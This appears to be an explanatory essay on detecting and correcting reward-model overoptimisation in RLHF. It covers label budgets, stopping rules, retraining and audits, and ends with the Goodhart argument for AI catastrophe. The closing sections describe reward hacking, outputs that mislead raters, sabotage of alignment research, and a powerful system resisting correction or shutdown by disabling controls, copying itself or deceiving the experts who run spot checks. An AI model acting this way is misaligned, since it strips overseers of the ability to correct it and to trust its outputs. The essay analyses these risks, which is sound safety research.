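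These calculations assume that the outputs already exist. Starace and colleagues estimated that producing one 12-hour attempt with o1 cost $400. If the developers had to pay $400 for every attempt they scored, the best split would be about 3% less efficient than having an expert label every attempt they generated.

The developers can also vary the number of expert labels as evidence builds up. Li tested this with a strong judge in place of experts and a cheap judge that cost an eighth as much. Running the cheap judge on every output and the strong judge on 30% of them cost about 43% (0.125 + 0.30) as much as running the strong judge on everything. Another version started with a low share of strong-judge labels and raised it as the evidence of a decline grew. This cost 21% to 28% as much as running the strong judge on everything, but it took longer to detect the decline. On the faintest declines,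 it did no better than a fixed share with the same budget.

The decision to collect extra labels should depend on the gold labels collected so far. Li also tried a published rule that used the cheap judge's scores to predict when a strong label would be informative. When the cheap judge overrated the outputs, the prediction stayed at zero, so the rule gave no reason to ask for more labels. A spot check that relied on the proxy to decide when to request expert labels could fail in the same way.

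## Stopping, rolling back or retraining after a check

Collecting more labels is the mildest response to a worrying result. Developers could also stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, strengthen the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, or retrain the proxy on new labels. The proxy–gold gap alone does not show which of these responses will help.

### What evidence each response needs

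Collecting more labels makes sense when the interval for the gap includes both acceptable and unacceptable values. At checkpoint 6 in the example, the true gap is 0.03 and the limit is 0.05, so the developers would need about 780 labels for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within the limit. If the extra labels follow an alarm, the developers should estimate the gap from the new labels alone, because samples that set off alarms tend to show a larger gap than the true one. For example, if the true gap is exactly 0.05 and the developers run a one-sided test at the 5% level on 200 labels, the samples that set off a false alarm will show an average gap of about 0.08.

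Developers can pause a run on little evidence, since they can resume from the saved checkpoint if the alarm turns out to be false. To end the run, they need evidence that further training will not improve the outputs. The gap cannot show this, because it can widen while quality is still rising, as it does up to checkpoint 6. The developers have to look directly at the gold scores, or at best-of-n samples from the current policy.

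Before rolling back, developers need evidence that the earlier checkpoint is better in some way that matters. Average quality often can't provide it, because 200 labels are too few to detect a fall as small as the 0.01 between checkpoints 6 and 10. A specific fault is a stronger reason to roll back, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Rolling back doesn't fix the cause of the drift, so the policy will probably drift again if developers resume training with the same proxy and settings.

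Strengthening the KL penalty is justified only if there is evidence that quality was higher when the policy was closer to its starting point. Even then, experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that it may do little more than slow the run down. A stronger penalty can also be the wrong change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether weakening the penalty could match their own method. Tuning its strength raised the gold score, but by less than their method did.

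Retraining the proxy needs the most labels. Experts have to identify what the proxy gets wrong and label enough examples to correct the error in a new proxy. The 200 labels from one checkpoint may be enough to reveal a fault, but they would add little to the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a typical reward model.

### Stopping after two falls

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple stopping rule for computing clusters that run many training jobs. The rule ends a run after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. In the main test, 80% of the jobs used RLHF, and 60% of those were "hacking" runs, whose quality peaked and then fell. The table compares the rule with two simpler ones. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were hacking runs, recall is the share of hacking runs that the rule stopped, and the false-positive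 rate is the share of healthy runs that it stopped.

| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 65% of planned training completed | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

A simulator generated all of these runs, drawing each run's scores from an assumed curve. Hacking runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then lost 0.10 to 0.30, while healthy runs kept improving to the end. The evaluations were automatic scores with random noise added. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing validation is a test on records of real training runs.

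The amount of computing the rule saved depended heavily on how often evaluation happened. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24.1% of the planned computing. The saving fell to 9.9% at the default interval of 15%, and to 0.7% at 30%. At the default interval, a run that peaks 60% of the way through shows its second fall at 90%, so the rule can correctly identify a hacking run but stop it too late to save much.

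Noise also lowered precision and recall. Both were 100% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. At 0.05, precision was 91.3% and recall was 88.9%, and at 0.12 they were 81.1% and 69.6%. Waiting for a third fall before stopping a job reduced the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, and waiting for a fourth reduced it to two.

These figures do not show how the rule would perform with sparse human labels. An average of 200 gold scores has a standard error of about 0.018, which is within the simulated range, but the fall in the ten-checkpoint example is much smaller than any simulated fall. The simulated healthy runs also kept improving throughout. If true quality is flat and the errors are independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and the chance of two consecutive falls somewhere in ten checks is 77%. A developer who used this rule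 on a run that had levelled off would therefore usually stop it because of noise.

### Stopping before quality can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for stopping training before true reward can start to fall. The rule requires a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ, but it doesn't need gold scores during the run.

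The rule comes from geometry. We can write a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Its average reward is then the dot product of this list with a list of rewards. The proxy and the true reward are directions in the space of such lists, once we remove any part that contributes the same amount under every policy, such as a constant added to every reward. We call the largest possible angle between these directions θ.

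An update moves the policy in some direction, at an angle φ to the proxy. The angle between the update and the true reward is then at most φ + θ. True reward cannot fall while that sum is 90° or less, which is the same as saying that cos φ is at least sin θ. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the proxy's reward list, ‖R₁‖. Training should therefore stop when

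proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × ‖R₁‖.

At first the policy can move straight towards higher proxy reward, so cos φ is 1. Later it reaches limits, for example when the probability of a bad action falls to zero. It then has to turn, and it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall. However, it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward that θ allows. If θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

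They suggest that developers could use expert judgement to estimate θ. A sample of ordinary outputs can give a very misleading estimate, as the earlier example with three possible outputs shows. Suppose the two common outputs have quality 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 1 and 0, while the rare one has quality 0.4 and a proxy score of 3. Across the starting policy's outputs, proxy scores and quality have a correlation of 0.59, which corresponds to an angle of about 54°. But θ weights every possible output equally, however rare, so the real angle is 124°. If the developers used 54° and the policy took the steepest path, the rule would stop training only after average quality had dropped from 0.74 to 0.58.

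### Retraining the proxy

Retraining tries to correct the proxy's errors on the outputs that the policy now writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy on these choices and optimised a policy with 410 million parameters against it. Most of the proxies had 70 million parameters.

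The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds. Pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting from the original policy each time worked best. Training the proxy on only the newest 1,000 comparisons worked less well but still clearly improved on the first round. The first round also used 1,000 comparisons, so some of the benefit must have come from using the current policy's outputs, not just from having more data.

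Combining reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores or their weights, did no better than using the latest one. But with larger, 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores came close to pooling the comparisons. Continuing from the latest policy was risky because policies that had exploited the proxy were hard to recover even after the proxy improved. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point helped on average but did not recover the worst runs. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every method, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third.

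This is a good reason to combine retraining with a rollback, but the evidence comes from small models and a synthetic gold standard. Wolf and colleagues trained each policy for 6,000 steps and scored 2,000 answers every 300 steps, or about 40,000 answers per policy. At five minutes per answer, experts would need more than 3,300 hours to score that many.

Retraining can also reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a game in which the policy's outputs become the next reward model's training data. A policy that took this into account would maximise

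r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩,

where r is the current reward for answer y to prompt x. I is the change in the reward model's parameters if that answer had slightly more weight in retraining, and g shows how changes in the parameters affect the policy's average reward. The second term therefore measures how much the answer would raise or lower future rewards. In their analysis, it discounts answers that the proxy overrates, since retraining would correct those scores.

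Ordinary training leaves this term out, so the policy keeps exploiting the current errors. In small experiments, the resulting collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Gauthier and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding an approximation of the term to training, including in a test with a language model of about a billion parameters. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit and nearly reaches it before the policy changes, which is a strong assumption for a large neural network.

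Developers can also retrain the proxy without collecting new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reused the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy had become more likely to write. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter policy, a gold reward model scored the policy's summaries higher than the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training, and 73.6% of the time after three stages of training with the retrained proxies.

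It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reweighting. To limit noise, the weights were raised to the power 0.001, which by itself would turn a weight of a million into about 1.01. The KL penalty was also changed to measure distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also can't correct how the proxy scores an exploit that appears nowhere in the old comparisons. It does leave all the new expert labels free for testing, which is useful for a spot check.

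### How using a check weakens it

If the developers choose the checkpoint with the highest average gold score, that score will overstate its quality. Suppose checkpoints 6 to 10 all have a true quality of 0.66, and experts label 200 outputs from each. The highest of five independent normal errors averages 1.16 standard errors above zero, or about 0.02 here, so the chosen checkpoint will score about 0.68. If its calibrated proxy averages 0.76, the measured gap will be 0.08, although the true gap is 0.10.

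| Equally good checkpoints compared | Average overstatement with 200 labels each | Average overstatement with 40 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.061 |

The chosen checkpoint's gold score overstates its quality less when that checkpoint is much better than the rest. The overstatement grows when the developers also choose between training runs, penalty strengths or retrained proxies, because with more options, it is more likely that one scores high by luck. Choosing by gold score is still sensible, but the developers need new labels to find out how good the chosen checkpoint is.

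Labels used to train a new proxy similarly lose their value as a test. A reward model can learn to score 200 labelled outputs almost perfectly while still overrating similar outputs that were not in its training data. The gap on the training labels would then be close to zero whatever the true gap was. Holding back some labels avoids this problem, but those labels still cover only outputs from the earlier policy. Once training resumes, the developers need labels for the new policy's outputs.

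A second reward model provides only a partly independent test. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using fresh human annotations as it went. A reward model that scored single responses guided reinforcement learning. To help catch reward hacking, the team evaluated new versions with both this model and another that compared pairs of responses. But both reward models started from the same Llama model and were trained on the same preference data, so they probably shared some errors. The team then ran A/B tests of eight deployed versions, and seven increased users' engagement. Engagement was the stated goal, so these tests measured the target directly, but they would not show whether the responses were good by any other standard.

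The developers can keep a check independent by following four rules:

1. Before training, divide the prompts at random into separate sets for training, monitoring and auditing. Keep variants of the same prompt in the same set.
2. Use the monitoring labels to raise alarms, choose checkpoints and adjust settings.
3. After choosing a checkpoint, have experts label its outputs on audit prompts that nobody has used before. Report its quality and its gap from these labels alone.
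4. Once a label has influenced a decision, do not use it in a later audit. It can still help to train the next proxy.

In the example, the developers could reserve 200 of their 2,000 labels for the final audit by labelling 180 outputs at each checkpoint instead of 200. This would widen the margin of error on average quality at each checkpoint only from ±0.035 to ±0.037. If the audit goes badly and they choose a different checkpoint, the audit has influenced the selection, so they would need another set of unused prompts to audit the new choice. Reserving enough prompts for several audits is therefore worthwhile.

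Retraining the proxy also changes its scale, so developers have to fit a new mapping f, using fresh labels on outputs from the policy that training will restart from. They can't directly compare the new gap with the old one, because each measures the error of a different proxy. Gold scores stay on the same scale if the experts' standards don't change, so developers can use them to tell whether the policy is better than it was before retraining.

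## Whether spot checks answer the Goodhart argument for catastrophe

For developers, Goodhart's law usually means some lost quality or wasted training. But according to a long-standing argument in AI safety, a powerful enough system that pursues an imperfect proxy will cause a disaster. Detecting and correcting drift is a possible answer, but whether it works depends on how fast the harm arrives and whether anyone can see it.

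### The argument and its gaps

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The proxy leaves out something that people value.
2. Strong optimisation of the proxy sacrifices what it leaves out.
3. With enough optimisation, the loss is large enough to be a disaster.
4. Therefore, enough optimisation of the proxy ends in disaster.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for language models, and even a proxy that leaves nothing out can fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant run by an agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the agent gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper traces this worry to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2009 that human value is "fragile", meaning that optimising for a slightly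 altered version of it could produce a world with little value.

Premise 2 has some experimental support, since gold scores rose and then fell when Gao and colleagues optimised policies against a proxy. But their gold standard was another reward model, and a falling score is far less serious than a disaster. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites these experiments as evidence that proxy and truth diverge. Its next step, which it labels as its own inference, is that the easiest way for a capable system to get a high score may be to act on the people who define and enforce the proxy.

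Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out what an extreme version of premise 3 requires. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. The argument for it is that an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to dismantle its surroundings for resources, that people need those surroundings to survive, and that a powerful enough agent will get around any restriction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

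Their hypothesis also doesn't specify how much optimisation is dangerous. A related post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, discusses whether the dangerous amount differs between wrong goals or is the same for all of them. If it differs, a better proxy may allow more training before it becomes dangerous.

### A formal version

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The world has several attributes, and the person always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. The proxy covers only some of the attributes.

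If the robot settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

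Suppose these two attributes start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, so utility is about 18.8. If the system raises the first pair together at the expense of the second, utility rises to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with 7.07 for each of the first pair and zero for the others. Utility is then 14.1, a quarter less than at the start.

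That loss is serious but hardly a catastrophe. A catastrophe is possible only if the omitted attributes can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can end below any given level if an omitted attribute's lower limit is low enough. Their proof assumes that pushing the state of the world far enough in any direction makes that state either impossible or undesirable.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the lower limits may not be that low. In one of his examples, optimising for happiness while ignoring beauty raises utility from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero. He also points out that the theorem excludes any utility measure with a floor, although proxies can fail even when utility has one.

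Neth suggests assuming instead that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than when they started. This supports premise 2 and a mild form of premise 3, but it doesn't show how much worse off people would be or how soon.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that more of one thing always means less of another, as a reviewer observed in NeurIPS's reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). But a language model's answers can become more accurate and clearer at the same time. The robot in the paper's model also acts directly on the world, whereas a policy in training may write outputs that nobody uses. None of this work shows that training a policy against a reward model would produce a system that reshapes the world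 as the robot does.

### The reply that developers can correct the proxy

The theorem assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens when a person can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice in that case is to switch the robot off immediately.

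The result is better if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly. In that case, the person chooses a proxy made of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. If the robot cannot change the world much before the next intervention, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.

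In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so the attributes at the lowest levels matter most. Revenue and engagement quality are the right targets at the start. Once all four attributes reach 5, the developers should stop, because raising the same two further would lose more than it gained.

To choose the attributes this way, the person has to know the true utility function. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that anyone who knew it could use it as the proxy, and that people are not aware of everything they care about most. Neth considers a less demanding strategy in which people stop optimising when things get worse, so they only have to know whether things are getting better or worse. A spot check is meant to provide roughly this information.

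In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano describes a setting where correction would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He presents this setting as a subproblem worth solving. It excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources.

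Applied to spot checks, the reply works if four conditions hold:

- Quality falls slowly compared with the time that developers need to detect and correct the fall.
- The gold labels register the harm.
- The developers can undo the harm.
- The developers act on the alarm, and the system does not stop them.

### How fast quality can fall

Suppose true quality falls by at most v per day, and D days pass between the start of the fall and its correction. Adding up the daily losses gives

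total fall in quality ≤ v × D.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not state this bound, but their model leads to a similar one. If the robot moves at speed ε or less and the person intervenes every δ days, the world moves at most εδ between interventions. If utility changes by at most G per unit of distance, it falls by at most Gεδ in that time.

In the ten-checkpoint example, suppose checkpoints are two days apart and quality starts to fall by 0.02 a day just after one of them. If the next check detects the fall and the labels arrive the same day, the delay is two days and quality falls by 0.04. If the labels take another eight days, the delay is ten days and quality falls by 0.20.

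If the developers release each new checkpoint to users, the total harm grows with the square of the delay. After t days each output is worse by vt, so with m outputs a day, the loss accumulated over a delay of D days is about mvD²/2. Cutting the delay from ten days to two makes the fall in quality five times smaller and the accumulated loss 25 times smaller.

The bound is useful only if v has a known limit. *Embedded Agency* says that a system's behaviour can change sharply, "often with little or no warning", when optimisation reaches cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal (extremal Goodhart).

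A spot check before optimisation begins cannot rule out catastrophe. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. If the agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, it is wrong about only one setting, yet strong optimisation would lead it to choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a random test would almost certainly miss the one that causes the crash.

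They prove more generally that, in a continuous world, for any sampled test of agreement, however strict, there is a proxy that passes it but drives human value to its minimum when optimised without limit. They construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the true values at the worst possible state. They concede that this proxy is not very natural, and that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

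Spot checks continue during optimisation, which gives more chances to catch the problem. One optimiser Cross and colleagues describe multiplies a state's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy value. Suppose a disastrous output starts at one in 10,000, and the odds of producing it rise tenfold between checkpoints. Its share of outputs then goes from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 9% and 50%. When its share is 1%, two checkpoints before it reaches half of all outputs, a sample of 200 has an 86% chance of containing at least one instance. If the odds rise 10,000-fold between checkpoints, the share jumps from 0.01% to 50% with no useful warning.

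Developers can limit such jumps by optimising less strongly. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of possible actions. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before optimisation. With q at 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million action can rise to at most one in 100,000.

### Harm that the labels miss

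If a failure's rate stays at one in 10,000 outputs, the 2,000 labels in the running example together have about an 18% chance of including at least one example of it. A million deployed outputs would contain about 100.

Optimists can reply that the Goodhart argument is about failures that optimisation makes more common, and that these become easier to find as training goes on. This is a good reply when the policy can use the same trick on most prompts. But some tricks may work only on a kind of prompt that appears once in every 10,000. Training could make the policy fail on all of those prompts without raising the overall failure rate above one in 10,000.

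Developers can also search for rare failures directly if they have some idea of what to look for. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a failure, and a detector selects 1% of outputs, including all the failures. Then one in 100 of the selected outputs is a failure, and labeling 200 of them gives an 87% chance of finding at least one. If the detector catches only half of the failures, that chance drops to 63%, and about 50 failures per million outputs are not among the selected outputs.

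Spot checks would not rule out catastrophe even if we knew the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues consider a test that checks a proxy only at that state. Any proxy that passes must value the state correctly, so optimising the proxy can't lead there. But it can still lead to states almost as bad, because the test doesn't check nearby states.

Some harms don't appear in any single output. Each recommendation can look reasonable while the whole set becomes less diverse, and an expert who reads one item at a time will not notice. Neth adds that the effects of optimising a proxy may be delayed, and that a fall in utility may have some other cause. The policy may also learn to produce outputs that mislead raters, so gold scores could rise while real quality falls.

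### Harm that nobody can undo

Developers can restore an earlier policy from a saved checkpoint, but this does not reverse what the later policy has already done. While a policy is in training and its outputs affect nobody, almost any fault wastes only computing time and labels. The optimistic reply is strongest at this stage and weakens once the policy has users or can act outside the test environment.

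If one output in 10,000 causes irreversible harm, the chance of at least one harmful output in the first 10,000 is 63%. Limiting a trial to 1,000 outputs lowers the chance to about 10%, but the trial will usually end without revealing the fault. The average loss per day is the wrong measure for irreversible harm, because even one failure may be unacceptable.

Some damage may be hard to reverse because nobody knows it happened. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, misaligned AI systems that developers trust to do alignment research could sabotage it "in ways we fail to notice or unwind". An alarm based on ordinary outputs might miss the sabotage, and returning to an earlier checkpoint would not repair research that developers had already relied on.

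### Whether anyone stops

Detecting drift with a spot check does no good if the developers carry on anyway. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some testers felt something was off. Neth notes that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep optimising a proxy they know is failing.

The system might also resist correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their solution depends on the robot not hindering the person's ability to change its goal. According to the argument that Kovarik and colleagues examine, this condition will not hold for a sufficiently powerful agent, which could work through people, copy itself, disable the controls or do something nobody had foreseen. Spot checks are among those controls, so such an agent could disable them or deceive the experts who carry them out.

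This objection is strong if the system has goals of its own and is capable enough to act on them, but a gap between proxy and gold scores is not evidence of either. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting AI systems to accept shutdown is arguably more tractable than finding the best proxy for every situation.
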